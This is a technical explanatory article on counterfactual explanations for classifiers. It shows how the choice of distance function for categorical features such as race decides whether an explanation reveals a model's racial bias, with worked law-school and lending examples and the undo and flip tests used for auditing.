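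The MAD version leaves every grade average exactly where it was, because the LSAT gives more score per unit of distance. From the spread of the data, the MAD is roughly 4 points for the LSAT and 0.25 for grades. One unit of distance therefore buys about 0.14 of predicted score through the LSAT and only about 0.02 through grades. (Race itself has a MAD of zero, so the formula sets no usable price for changing it.)

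### The sentences for the five students

Wachter and colleagues turned the last column into sentences that list only what changed. Person 3's sentence begins "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'", and ends with an average predicted score. Person 4's sentence is the same except that the LSAT score is 35.8. The only change listed for the white students is the LSAT score, which becomes 34.0 for Person 1, 32.4 for Person 2 and 34.9 for Person 5.

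Persons 3 and 4 need changes to both race and LSAT score to reach an average prediction. Changing Person 3's race alone would raise the prediction from −0.77 to about −0.19, which is still below average. Changing the LSAT score alone would mean raising Person 3's by about 22 points, to 50, and Person 4's to about 52, but the highest score in the data is 48.

The effect of race extends beyond these two students. By the same estimates, being black lowers a student's prediction as much as losing 17 LSAT points would. The network would give a black student with a grade average of 4.0 and the top LSAT score a prediction of almost exactly 0. Russell similarly writes that models trained on this dataset typically predict below-average results for any black student, whatever their exam scores.

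Race can have this large an effect on a model's predictions and still add little to its overall accuracy. When Kusner and colleagues removed race and sex from a model that predicted the same grades, its typical error rose only from 0.873 to 0.894. Only about 6 percent of the students are black, so an error measure averaged over all students barely reflects how the model treats black students.

### Race in the white students' results

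The explanations for white students never include race, though the network's treatment of them depends on it just as much. This dependence was visible before Wachter and colleagues held race to 0 or 1. In the first table, Persons 1 and 2 needed lower predictions, and the search moved their race values towards black, to 0.3 and 0.9. Person 5 needed a higher prediction, and the search moved the value the other way, to −1.0. The scaled squares gave the same pattern with smaller numbers. These values could not describe real people, but their direction showed how the network used race. The separate runs removed both the impossible values and this evidence of dependence.

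The fractional values weren't a reliable sign, though. In the MAD version, Person 5's race changed to 0.1, slightly towards black, although the aim was a higher prediction. That change lowered the prediction, so the LSAT score had to rise to 35.8 to compensate. With race left at 0, a score of 34.9 was enough, so the search that could change race had missed a nearer point. Russell gives a reason to expect such misses. The weight $\lambda$ has to be large for the output to match the target, and the objective then forms a deep, narrow valley along the boundary, where a gradient search becomes unstable.

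When race can only be 0 or 1, each white student's explanation omits it, but for a different reason. Person 5's prediction has to rise to reach the target, and changing race to black would lower it. Changing Person 1's race to black would lower the prediction from 0.17 to about −0.41, which is below the target of 0 (the average). The student would then have to gain about 12 LSAT points to reach the target, whereas losing 5 points is enough if race stays the same.

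For Person 2, the close case, changing race to black and adding about one LSAT point would have the same effect as losing 15.6 points. Which change is smaller depends entirely on how many LSAT points a change of race equals in the distance function. Wachter and colleagues use the contrast between black and white students to warn that an explanation that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

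### Later runs on the same data

Two years later, Russell returned to the same five students, this time using a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The imagined school rejected anyone the model predicted would do worse than average. A white student's prediction now only had to fall below 0 rather than reach it exactly, so overshooting no longer counted against a change of race.

Russell also replaced the gradient search with mixed-integer programming, which restricts race to 0 or 1 within a single run. Separate runs for each value take little computation when there is one yes-or-no feature, but the number of runs multiplies with every feature that has special values. Russell estimates that a credit dataset from FICO would require about 4 million runs per explanation. After finding one explanation, the new method forbids that change and solves again, which produces a list of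 explanations ordered by distance.

| Person | Changes that would reverse the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | LSAT 33.9; or grade average 2.5; or black |
| 2 | LSAT 32.3; or black |
| 3 | LSAT 31.6 and not black |
| 4 | LSAT 38.8 and not black |
| 5 | LSAT 36.4 |

Race now appears in the lists of explanations for both white students whom the model favoured. In each case, changing race alone is enough to change the prediction, so a flip test would have found the same thing. But race comes last in both lists, so an auditor who asked for just the nearest explanation would again have seen only a test score. Russell notes that the 2017 distance function heavily penalised changes of race because black students are so rare in the data. If the network had been slightly less biased, changing the LSAT score might have been the nearer option for black students too, and the experiment might never have revealed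 the bias.

*Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) describes a similar case of a test score hiding the role of race. The model predicts whether a student will pass the bar exam, and lowering one student's LSAT to below 19.25 was enough to change the prediction. This explanation gave no hint of bias, but it required a drop of about 15 points. When the researchers required the LSAT to stay above 25, the student's race became one of the factors that could change the prediction. They then checked the data for black male students with a grade average of 3 and an LSAT below 19.5, and found that all of them had failed.

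Another way to detect dependence on race is to combine many explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) averages the changes across explanations for all 884 students whom a model predicted would fail the bar exam. Most of the changes were towards higher grades and test scores, but there was also a net shift of 6.2 percent towards white and of 4.8 percent away from black. If each explanation assigns a student to one race, the net shift towards white amounts to about one student in sixteen, which someone reading only a handful of explanations could easily have missed.

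## Measuring distance when a feature is a category

Person 2 in the law-school experiment is a white student with an LSAT score of 48, whose prediction would fall below average with about 16 fewer LSAT points or with a change of race to black. Which change counts as smaller depends on the distance a formula assigns to switching a category from one value to another. A difference in income is an amount of money that only needs to be scaled, but a difference in race has no amount, so whoever writes the distance function has to choose a number. That number differs so much between published formulas that, for Person 2, a change of race can count as the same distance as one LSAT point or as a greater distance than any number of LSAT points.

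Each formula comes from the work named with it. The distances and worked examples are calculated from those formulas and don't appear in the works. The conversions into LSAT points are rough. They assume that scores have a range of 37 points, a standard deviation of about 6 and a MAD of about 4, and that 6 percent of students are black.

### Integer codes and one-hot codes

The crudest method is to number the categories and subtract. In *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, Wilson and Martinez studied distances for classifiers that label a new case by finding the most similar past cases. They note that subtraction makes little sense when, for example, six colours are numbered from 1 for red to 6 for white.

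Suppose a lender numbers races alphabetically, with Asian as 0, black as 1, Hispanic as 2 and white as 3. The distance to white is then 3 for an Asian applicant and 1 for a Hispanic applicant, so race will appear more often in Hispanic applicants' explanations purely because of the alphabetical order. A gradient search also has to move an Asian applicant's race through black and Hispanic to reach white.

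Integer codes cause no problem if the distance function ignores their order. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) uses 0 for male, 1 for female and 2 for non-binary, but treats the numbers only as names. With only two races, the order can't matter, but the scale still does. In the unscaled version of the law-school experiment, a change of race added as much distance as a change of one LSAT point.

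One-hot encoding removes the order. If black is (1, 0, 0) and white is (0, 1, 0), the two rows differ in two places. Adding the absolute differences, which gives the L1 distance, puts the price at 2. The straight-line or L2 distance is

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2}=\sqrt 2\approx 1.41$$

With a full set of one-hot columns, every pair of races is the same distance apart, which is 2 under L1. That distance depends on the encoding. If a single column records two races as 0 and 1, the L1 distance between them is 1. Many programs also drop one of the one-hot columns because the others imply it. If they drop the column for white, the distance from black to white is 1 and the distance from black to Asian is 2.

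The doubled distance matters most when the numerical features range from 0 to 1, as they often do. Under L1, a change of race then counts for twice as much distance as a move from the lowest test score in the data to the highest, so Person 2's nearest explanation will always be the loss of 16 points. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid the doubling by taking the largest difference between the two rows, which is 1, instead of adding the differences up.

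### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation makes the price of a race change depend on how many people of each race are in the data. If a 0/1 column has a 1 for a share $p$ of people, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and a change from 0 to 1 costs

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is 2 when the two groups are equal in size, 2.5 when one group makes up 20 percent of the data, about 4.2 when it makes up 6 percent, and about 10 when it makes up 1 percent.

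For Person 2, changing race counts as a distance of 4.2 standard deviations, equal to about 25 LSAT points. Lowering the LSAT score by 16 points is a smaller change, so the explanation leaves race out. Suppose instead that half the students in the data were black and the network made the same predictions. The distance for changing race would fall to 2 standard deviations, or 12 points, and the explanation would change race instead of the LSAT score. With the predictions still unchanged, the explanation switches to race when black students make up about 18 percent of the data.

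With more than two races, the effect is strongest for the smallest groups. If the data is 60 percent white, 30 percent black and 1 percent Native American, and each one-hot column is divided by its own standard deviation, switching between black and white adds about 4.2 to the L1 distance, while switching between Native American and white adds about 12. A Native American applicant would therefore be much less likely than a black applicant to learn that race had hurt their application, even if it had hurt both equally.

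Squaring makes the distance between categories depend even more on group size. Dividing the change by the standard deviation and then squaring gives a distance of 4 when the two groups are equal in size and 17.7 when one group is a 6 percent minority. Wachter and colleagues' printed formula squares the change before dividing, which would give 2 and 4.2. The very small grade changes in their published counterfactuals fit better with the usual method of dividing first, so the printed formula may contain an error.

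### When the MAD is zero

Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing by the MAD because outliers barely affect it. For a column that records race, this causes a division by zero. Suppose 6 percent of students have a 1 in the column and the rest have a 0. The median is 0, and 94 percent of students are at distance 0 from it, so the median distance, which is the MAD, is also 0.

Changing race then adds 1/0 to the distance. Leaving race unchanged adds 0/0, which is undefined, so a program that followed the formula literally couldn't calculate the distance to any point.

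The MAD is zero whenever more than half of the observations share one value, which a contributor to the statistics forum of Stack Exchange calls the exact fit property. Other measures of spread that resist outliers have a similar weakness. A 0/1 column has a nonzero MAD only if the two groups are exactly equal in size. The median is then 0.5 by the usual convention, every value lies 0.5 away from it, and switching groups counts as a distance of 2. One extra student in either group makes that distance infinite. Numerical columns can also have a MAD of zero, for instance if most people in the data report no capital gains.

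Wachter and colleagues' account of their method gives no rule for a feature whose MAD is zero. They must have assigned a finite distance to a change of race, because their explanations changed the race of two black students. If their search kept the nearer result of its two runs for each student, the published explanations give a rough estimate of that distance. Changing race reduced the required change in LSAT score by about 17 points each for Persons 3 and 4, so the distance must have been equivalent to less than 17 points. It would have reduced the required change by about 14 points for Person 2, but the search left that person's race unchanged, so the distance must have been equivalent to more than 14 points. That puts it between about 3.6 and 4.2 MADs of the LSAT score.

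Substituting the standard deviation for the missing MAD would give 4.2, at the edge of that range. Russell later remarked that the distance penalised race changes heavily because black students were so rare, which also suggests a substitute of this kind, since the MAD is zero however rare they are. This is only a guess, and the comparison between runs may not have worked, because Person 2's answer in the unscaled version doesn't fit the stated procedure.

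Current software works around the problem. The DiCE documentation describes a function that computes MADs and, if one is zero or less, "returns a practical value instead". The explanation can depend on which value is used. Suppose someone loads race into such a program as a number. With a replacement MAD of 1, changing race would add as much distance as changing the LSAT score by 4 points, and Person 2's explanation would be a change of race. With a replacement of 0.01, it would add as much distance as 400 points, and race would never appear in an explanation. The Stack Exchange contributor objects to such fixes because they replace the missing number with an arbitrary one.

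### Counting mismatches

DiCE normally avoids the zero-MAD problem for race because it uses the MAD only for continuous features. For a category, the distance is 1 if the value has changed and 0 if it hasn't. Mothilal and colleagues average each kind of feature separately:

$$\frac{1}{d_{cont}}\sum_{p}\frac{|c^p-x^p|}{\mathrm{MAD}_p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{d_{cat}}\sum_{p}I(c^p\neq x^p)$$

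Here $d_{cont}$ and $d_{cat}$ are the numbers of continuous and categorical features, and $I$ is 1 for a mismatch. Changing one categorical feature adds $1/d_{cat}$ to the total, and moving one continuous feature by one MAD adds $1/d_{cont}$. If the two averages have equal weight, changing one categorical feature adds as much distance as moving one continuous feature by $d_{cont}/d_{cat}$ MADs.

Their version of the COMPAS data has one continuous feature and four categorical ones, so changing race adds as much distance as moving the continuous feature by a quarter of one MAD. The LendingClub data has four of each kind, so changing a category equals moving a continuous feature by a full MAD. That data has no race column, but it includes the borrower's state. The German credit data has five continuous features and fifteen categorical ones, so changing a category equals a move of a third of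 a MAD.

So the distance added by changing race depends on how many other categorical columns the data has. Adding four irrelevant categorical columns to the COMPAS data would halve that distance, to an eighth of a MAD, even if the model ignored all four. Mothilal and colleagues show an explanation in which a COMPAS defendant would have got bail if he or she had been Caucasian. The small distance may have helped that explanation to appear, though DiCE is also designed to produce varied explanations. The distance used during the search may also differ from the published one, because the search works on one-hot entries and a complete change of category alters two of them.

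A second family of formulas scales numerical features by their range. The Heterogeneous Euclidean-Overlap Metric (HEOM), as Wilson and Martinez define it, gives each feature a distance of

$$d_a(x,y)=\begin{cases}0\text{ or }1 & \text{for a category that matches or differs}\\[2pt] |x-y|/\text{range}_a & \text{for a number}\end{cases}$$

and takes the square root of the sum of squares. Brughmans and colleagues use the same distances in NICE but simply add them. Gower's distance, which Virgolin and Fracaros describe as common for mixed data, averages them in its usual form. In all three versions, a change of race alone costs as much as moving one test score from the bottom of its range to the top. For Person 2 that is 37 LSAT points.

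The range also depends on the most extreme values in the data. If a lender's applicants earn between 10,000 and 1,010,000, a change of race counts as the same distance as a raise of 1,000,000. An applicant who could get the loan by earning 5,000 more would see race in her explanation only if a change of race counted as less than a two-hundredth of that distance. Wilson and Martinez mention that people often trim the highest and lowest few percent of values before computing a range. Trimming would reduce the raise equivalent to a change of race here, perhaps by a factor of ten, without any change to the model.

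| Distance function | Cost of a race change | Equivalent in LSAT points | Person 2's nearest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 column, no scaling | 1 | 1 | Race |
| One-hot, scores scaled to 0–1, L1 | 2 | 74 | LSAT |
| One-hot, scores scaled to 0–1, L2 | 1.41 | 52 | LSAT |
| Standard deviation, 6% black | 4.2 | 25 | LSAT |
| Standard deviation, 50% black | 2 | 12 | Race |
| MAD as printed | Infinite | Infinite | LSAT |
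| DiCE's printed averages | 1 | 8 | Race |
| HEOM or Gower | A full range | 37 | LSAT |

Even when a mismatch always counts as a distance of 1, the result can depend on how the formula combines features. Karimi and colleagues allow three ways. Counting the altered features makes a change of race equal to a change of one LSAT point, so Person 2's two options tie and the solver may return either. Adding the distances gives the 37 points in the table. Taking only the largest single distance makes a change of race as large as any change can be, because no numerical feature can move by more than its full range. Race then can't appear in an explanation if some valid point changes no category and moves every numerical feature by less than its full range. But once race has changed, every other feature can change without increasing the distance.

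### Prices learned from the data

A mismatch score treats all races as equally different. Duong, Li and Xu (2021), in *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models*, object that a score of 0 or 1 can't express how similar two categories are. The value-difference metric, which dates from 1986, measures similarity by outcomes. In the simplified form that Wilson and Martinez give, the distance between categories $a$ and $b$ is

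$$\text{vdm}(a,b)=\sum_{c}\big|P(c\mid a)-P(c\mid b)\big|^q$$

Here $P(c\mid a)$ is the share of people in category $a$ who had outcome $c$, and $q$ is usually 1 or 2. In their example of a program that recognises apples, red and green are close together because both colours suggest an apple, while blue is far from both.

With two outcomes and $q=1$, the distance between two racial groups in a lender's records is twice the gap in their approval rates. If the lender approved 60 percent of white applicants and 55 percent of black applicants, the distance is 0.1. If it approved 60 percent and 20 percent, the distance is 0.8. The more unequally the lender treated the two groups in the past, the larger the distance, and the more likely an explanation is to name income instead of race.

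This makes sense for the metric's original purpose of predicting outcomes, where a difference in outcomes between two categories matters. Wilson and Martinez tested their extensions of the metric on 48 datasets and got higher average accuracy than with three earlier distances on the datasets that mixed numbers and categories. A search for dependence on race needs something close to the opposite, a small distance between races whose outcomes differ. Equal approval rates also cause trouble, because changing race then adds nothing to the distance, and race can appear in an explanation that would work just as well without it.

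Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, brought such metrics into the counterfactual search. They compute a modified version from the model's own predictions, so the distance between two races grows with the disparity in the model being examined. If the law-school network puts about half of the white students above average and almost none of the black students, the simplified formula with $q=1$ gives a distance of about 1 between the two races. That equals a change of 37 LSAT points if scores are scaled by their range. A change of race would appear in Person 2's explanation only if the gap between the two groups were below about 21 percentage points.

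Small groups make these distances unreliable. If the data contains three people of some race, their approval rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, and one decision can change the distance by 2/3. For a category that never occurs in the training data, the formula divides zero by zero. Wilson and Martinez set the shares to 0 in that case, so with $q=1$ the unseen category is 1 away from every category that does occur.

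Van Looveren and Klaise's other option is an association-based metric, which compares categories by the other features in the record and ignores the outcome. Two races are far apart if their members tend to differ in income, occupation or address. In a segregated city, a change of race would therefore count as a large distance even if the lender had treated everyone alike. Both authors work at the software company Seldon, whose *cfproto cat adult ohe*, a worked example on the Adult data, lets the user pick either metric or combine them.

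The method then has to turn each category into a single number that the search can raise or lower. It uses multidimensional scaling, which places the categories along a line so that the gaps between them match the computed distances as closely as possible. Two races fit exactly, but three races that are all 1 apart don't, because three points on a line can't all be equally far from one another. The least-squares fit puts them at 0, 2/3 and 4/3, which makes one pair twice as far apart as either of the others. Nothing in the data determines which pair that is, so the order of the races is arbitrary.

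Duong and colleagues avoid the line by using an encoder, a network that converts values into points in a space it has learned. The distance between two categories is the squared distance between their points:

$$\left\|Q_\phi(x')-Q_\phi(x)\right\|_2^2$$

The distance assigned to a change of race depends on what the encoder $Q_\phi$ learned from the data, and retraining the encoder could change it. Duong and colleagues consider it an advantage that nobody has to assign weights to categories by hand. For an audit, however, a learned distance is a drawback, because anyone reading an explanation that doesn't change race needs to know how much distance changing it would have added.

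### Setting the price by hand

Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the distance between categories on how common each category is, but decided against it because frequency may have little to do with how hard a change is to make. A university degree is hard to get however many people already have one. By that reasoning, a change of race should count as an infinite distance, since an applicant can't make it. That suits recourse, but an audit needs the distance to be small. No true number of LSAT points equals a change of race, so the distance has to depend on the purpose of the explanation.

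Several methods let the user set it. Afrabandpey and Spranger (2022), in *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints*, multiply each mismatch by a difficulty value $\gamma_j$:

$$\sum_{j}\gamma_j\,I(c_j\neq x_j)$$

They intended the person receiving the explanation to supply the values. One borrower may find it easy to move house, while another would rather change the number of instalments. In their user study, participants liked explanations that used these personal values slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Turbal and colleagues allow similar weights in a mixed distance, although ElliCE's published experiments use plain squared distance. DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* explains how to give a feature a higher weight so that the search is less likely to change it.

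Setting $\gamma$ to zero for race means that changing race adds nothing to the distance. The explanation then includes a change of race whenever that reduces the other changes a person needs, even slightly. If changing race alone reverses the decision, the nearest point is at distance zero, and the search is in effect a flip test. As $\gamma$ rises, fewer people's explanations include race, and an infinite $\gamma$ rules out changing it.

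### Relaxation and rounding

A gradient search needs both a distance between categories and a way to move between them in small steps. DiCE therefore allows fractions in the one-hot encoding during the search and picks the largest entry at the end. During the search, the model receives inputs such as "60 percent black and 40 percent white". A network will return a score for that input even though the input describes nobody, and the score may be very different from the score for either race.

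The bank's model in the earlier examples approves applicants whose income minus twice their debt is at least 25,000. Suppose it also subtracts 8,000 from the total of any applicant recorded as black. A black applicant earns 45,000 and owes 8,000, so her total is 21,000 and the model rejects her. The search changes her race to 0.6 black and 0.4 white, which reduces the deduction to 4,800, and raises her income by 800. Her total is now 25,000, so the model approves her.

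Rounding then sets her race back to fully black, because 0.6 is the larger entry. The full deduction applies again, the total falls to 21,800, and the bank rejects the rounded point. The explanation would be that a raise of 800 is enough, when she needs 4,000. It would also leave out race, even though the search used race to get her over the threshold.

That is why someone has to run the model again on every rounded point, which takes a single query. If the point fails, the search can continue with race fixed at its rounded value, or try the other races one at a time. A point that passes may still contain unnecessary changes. If the search had stopped at 0.4 black and 0.6 white, rounding would have made the applicant white, with a total of at least 29,000, and any raise the search had added would have been unnecessary.

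A search that minimizes squared distance is especially likely to return fractional values for race. Changing two one-hot entries by 0.4 each adds $0.4^2+0.4^2=0.32$ to the distance, which is 16 percent of what a complete switch adds, but in a linear model it has 40 percent of the effect. An L1 distance grows in proportion to the change, so a fractional change has no such advantage in a linear model, though it can have one in a network that responds nonlinearly to race.

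Van Looveren and Klaise round earlier. Each time the search changes a category's number, their method maps it to the closest real category before running the model, so the model is never given a mixture. The drawback is that small changes don't affect the prediction until the number passes the midpoint between two categories, so something else has to guide the search past that point. Their method uses a prototype, a typical example of the target class.

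Exact solvers and NICE work only with complete categories, so they don't need to round.

### Separate runs for each category

The law-school experiment avoids rounding by doing a separate run for each value of race, but each additional categorical feature multiplies the number of runs by its number of values. A lender that records five races, two sexes, ten occupations and fifty states would need $5\times2\times10\times50=5{,}000$ runs to explain one decision, not counting restarts to avoid local minima. The German credit data has fifteen categorical features. Even if each had only two values, explaining one person's decision would take $2^{15}=32{,}768$ runs, and a test on 500 people would take more than 16 million. Van Looveren and Klaise call the approach computationally demanding for this reason.

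An auditor who cares only about race needs far fewer runs of the search. With five races, five runs are enough if the search holds the other categorical features fixed, or treats them as continuous and rounds the results. These runs may miss a nearer point that changes both race and occupation, but they do show what changes would reach the target prediction for each race.

Running a separate search for each race also removes most of the difficulty of deciding how much distance a change of race should add. Race is fixed within a run, so that distance is a constant and can't influence the search. It matters only when someone compares the runs to pick the closest counterfactual, and an auditor can keep all the results instead. For Person 2, the run with race fixed at white lowers the LSAT score by about 16 points, and the run with race fixed at black needs no further change. Race would therefore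 have appeared in the explanation if changing it counted for less than about 16 LSAT points, and this threshold doesn't depend on the distance anyone chose for a change of race.

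## What a changed or unchanged race proves

Wachter and colleagues claim that if a counterfactual explanation changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. They also claim that an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because an explanation describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. The short proof of the first claim holds only for certain distance functions and only when the search has found the nearest valid point. Many searches don't meet those conditions, but one extra run of the model can compensate.

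### Proof that a changed race shows dependence

Suppose the distance function adds up a separate amount for each feature, and the amount is zero if the feature stays the same and positive if it changes:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k d_k(x_k,x'_k)$$

Let $x'$ be the nearest valid point to an applicant $x$, and suppose its race differs from hers. Copy $x'$, put her own race back, and call the result $x''$. Its distance from the applicant is

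$$d(x,x'')=d(x,x')-d_{\text{race}}(x,x')$$

which is smaller than the distance to $x'$. But $x'$ was the nearest valid point, so $x''$ can't be valid. The model therefore gives the desired output for $x'$ but not for $x''$, and these two records differ only in race. That is direct dependence.

The penalty for changing category can be any positive number. If it is zero, $x''$ is no nearer than $x'$ and may be just as valid, so the proof fails. Straight-line distance works too, because it increases whenever the sum of squares does.

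The proof also fails for a distance function that counts only the largest single change. Once another category has changed, race can change too without adding to the distance, so a counterfactual may change race even if the model ignores it. Some of the age changes that Karimi and colleagues found with this kind of distance may have been unnecessary too. But when they held age fixed and searched again, the distance rose by a third on average, so many of the changes must have been necessary.

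The proof can still hold when the search returns a point slightly farther away than the nearest counterfactual. If changing race adds more to the distance than the tolerance of an exact solver such as MACE, restoring the original race gives a point closer than any valid counterfactual. When the distance is an average over twelve features, a race change adds 1/12, or about 0.083, far more than a tolerance of 0.001.

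Both records in the proof may differ from the applicant's own. If so, they show that the model responds to race for someone who has already made all the other changes in the explanation, but not whether changing race alone would have reversed her decision.

### A lender with two thresholds

Suppose a lender accepts white applicants who score at least 5 and black applicants who score at least 8. The distance between an applicant and a counterfactual is the number of points the score changes, plus a fixed amount if race changes.

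A black applicant with a score of 2 could get the loan by gaining 6 points, or by becoming white and gaining 3. Her explanation, which gives the smaller change, includes race only if changing race counts as less than 3 points. Yet changing her race alone would not change the decision, because the lender also rejects white applicants with a score of 2.

The lender rejects a black applicant with a score of 6 but would have accepted a white applicant with the same score. The black applicant would also have gotten the loan with 2 more points, so an explanation that reports only the smallest change leaves out race if changing race counts as a larger change than 2 points.

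Rejected white applicants never see race in an explanation, because being black would only raise the threshold they have to reach. Accepted white applicants could see it if the lender explained approvals too, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. A white applicant accepted with a score of 6 would lose the loan if their score dropped just below 5 or if they were black.

| Applicant | Decision | Does changing race alone reverse it? | Explanation includes race if the cost is |
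|---|---|---|---|
| Black, score 2 | Rejected | No | Below 3 |
| Black, score 6 | Rejected | Yes | Below 2 |
| Black, score 7 | Rejected | Yes | Below 1 |
| White, score 2 | Rejected | No | Never |
| White, score 6 | Accepted | Yes | Below 1 |
| White, score 9 | Accepted | No | Below 3 |

The closer a black applicant's score is to 8, the less likely the explanation is to include race. If changing race counts as much as changing the score by 2 points, every black applicant below 6 gets an explanation that includes race, even those below 5, whom the lender would have rejected whatever their race. Those between 6 and 8 lost the loan only because of their race, but their explanations include only a higher score.

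A small increase in the cost of changing race can also hide the lender's rule completely. Suppose the scores of rejected black applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Race appears in 75 percent of their explanations when the cost is 2, in 64 percent when it is 2.9, and in none when it is 3.1.

Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, describe a similar case in which the protected attribute is sex. A bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned €100,000 instead of €50,000. This is true, but she would also have got it on her actual salary if she had been male. They argue that an adequate explanation has to expose such a bias, which the bank's statement about income doesn't do.

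A counterfactual explanation can include a protected attribute even when an equally near one leaves it out. Karimi and colleagues measured distance by the number of altered features and found 66 people whose nearest counterfactual changed age. When they held age fixed, 27 of the 66 could still get the better prediction by changing a single feature, either occupation or capital gains. These counterfactuals were exactly as near as the original ones, so the solver could have returned them instead.

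### Reasons behind a decision that race didn't change

The lender's use of race can be visible even in a decision that changing the applicant's race alone wouldn't reverse. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) look for sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of the applicant's characteristics that guarantee the decision whatever else the record contains. The decision about the black applicant with a score of 2 has two sufficient reasons. One is that her score is below 5, and the other is that she is black and her score is below 8.

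Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing protected features alone would reverse it. They prove that this happens exactly when every sufficient reason for the decision includes a protected feature. The rejection of the black applicant with a score of 2 isn't biased, because "below 5" is enough by itself. At a score of 6, the only sufficient reason is "black and below 8", so the rejection is biased. They also prove that a model makes at least one biased decision exactly when some decision it makes has a sufficient reason that includes a protected feature. "Black and below 8" is also a sufficient reason for the rejection at 2, so that unbiased rejection proves that the lender makes biased decisions about other people. For a white applicant with a score of 2, the only sufficient reason is "below 5", so that rejection doesn't show that the lender uses race.

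In one example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions, which are passing an entrance exam, being male and coming from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her admission is unbiased, because her grades and exam result guarantee it. But her grades and home town would also have guaranteed it, so the college must treat some pair of applicants differently because of where they come from.

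The method requires yes-or-no features and a model that someone has turned into a suitable logical circuit. An auditor who can only submit inputs and see outputs cannot use it.

### Searches for which the proof fails

Suppose another lender ignores race and accepts everyone who scores 5 or higher. An explanation that changes race would be misleading here, but a search can produce one in several ways.

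The search may stop at a local minimum. If it starts from random values, it may begin with the applicant's race changed to white, reach a score of 5 and stop there. Restoring the original race would give a nearer point that is also valid. The law-school search missed a nearer point in this way for Person 5.

Plausibility constraints can also cause unnecessary race changes if they restrict combinations of features. Constraints on single features, such as a rule that income must stay within a certain range or that age can only increase, are harmless because restoring the applicant's own race can't break them. But suppose the lender also considers postcode, and nearly everyone in the favoured postcode is white. The search moves a black applicant to that postcode and, because the point must resemble the training data, changes her race to white as well. The lender would accept her with her own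 race restored, but the search has excluded that point as implausible. The same can happen when a search requires a point to be valid under several models, as ElliCE does.

A diversity term, such as the determinant that DiCE subtracts from its total, can directly favor a change of race. Suppose DiCE is generating two explanations for the COMPAS data, which has four categorical features, and the two are identical until one of them changes race. Under the printed formulas and weights, the distance term rises by 0.0625, but the determinant rises from 0 to 0.36. The total falls by about 0.30, which is an improvement by DiCE's measure even if the model ignores race. Changing any of the other three categorical features instead would have the same effect.

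Methods that produce several explanations in sequence have a milder form of this problem. MACE can require each new explanation to differ from all the previous ones in at least one feature. Only the first explanation is then the nearest valid point, and a later one may include a race change only because of this requirement.

### The undo test

An auditor can put the original race back into the counterfactual point and run the model again. If the output changes, the model depends directly on race, because the two records differ only in race. This test works for any search method, distance function or constraint used to find the counterfactual, and it takes one query.

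Suppose the lender with two thresholds rejects the black applicant with a score of 2, and the explanation is "white, with a score of 5". Changing her race back gives a black applicant with a score of 5, whom the lender also rejects, so the test reveals that the lender uses race. If a poor search had returned "white, with a score of 9", the test would have missed this, because the lender accepts everyone with a score of 9 and changing her race back would have made no difference.

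The order in which an auditor undoes changes can matter too. Suppose a bank approves anyone who is white or a manager, and the explanation for a rejected black clerk changes her race and occupation to make her a white manager. If the auditor restores only her race, the result is a black manager, whom the bank still approves, so the test misses the dependence on race. Restoring her occupation first instead gives a white clerk, whom the bank also approves. Restoring her race then gives the original clerk, whom the bank rejects, so the test detects the dependence. An auditor looking for dependence on race should therefore undo the other unnecessary changes before restoring race.

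Fernández-Loría and colleagues in effect include a more general version of this test when they require an explanation to be irreducible, meaning that no smaller set of its changes would reverse the decision. If an irreducible explanation includes race, the undo test is certain to succeed. Asher and colleagues have a similar condition. Checking irreducibility in full takes more work than undoing race alone, since an explanation with six changes has 62 smaller sets to try. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) charts which of these sets are enough to reverse the decision, and includes an example in which a change of occupation is unnecessary.

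One of DiCE's explanations doesn't need the undo test, because undoing its only change would restore the original record, for which the prediction is known. Mothilal and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It predicted that an African-American woman over 45, who was charged with a felony and had 10 prior offences, would reoffend. One of the four explanations for her changed only her race, to Caucasian, which changed the prediction.

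Another of her explanations changed her race to Hispanic and reduced her prior offences from 10 to 0. This one does need the test, because DiCE doesn't undo unnecessary changes to categories. A third explanation gives some reason to think the race change was unnecessary. It also reduced her prior offences to 0, but it changed her sex to male and left her African-American. The model therefore predicts that an African-American man with no prior offences and an otherwise identical record won't reoffend. It might well predict the same for a woman, but checking would require running the model on her record with only the prior offences changed.

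### The flip test

The undo test changes race at the counterfactual point, while the flip test changes it in the applicant's own record. The flip test is simpler if an auditor already suspects that the model depends on race, because it needs no distance function or search. With two races, it takes one extra query per applicant. For the black applicant with a score of 6, it shows whether changing race alone would change the prediction, which the nearest counterfactual explanation may not show.

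*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) proves that, for models with yes-or-no features, changing protected features alone reverses a decision exactly when some counterfactual explanation consists only of protected features. Such an explanation therefore exists for anyone who fails a flip test, which changes only protected features. A search for counterfactuals may instead return an explanation that changes the person's features less. An auditor would find the protected-only explanation by asking for every irreducible one, meaning every explanation in which all the changes are needed to reverse the decision.

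The flip test shows no change for the black applicant with a score of 2, so an auditor has to run it on many people. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) automated this in *Fairness Testing* with a program called Themis. It generates random inputs, changes only the characteristic in question, and estimates the fraction of possible inputs for which the output changes. They call this fraction the causal discrimination score. Themis doesn't need data on which decisions are correct, since it only checks whether two outputs are the same.

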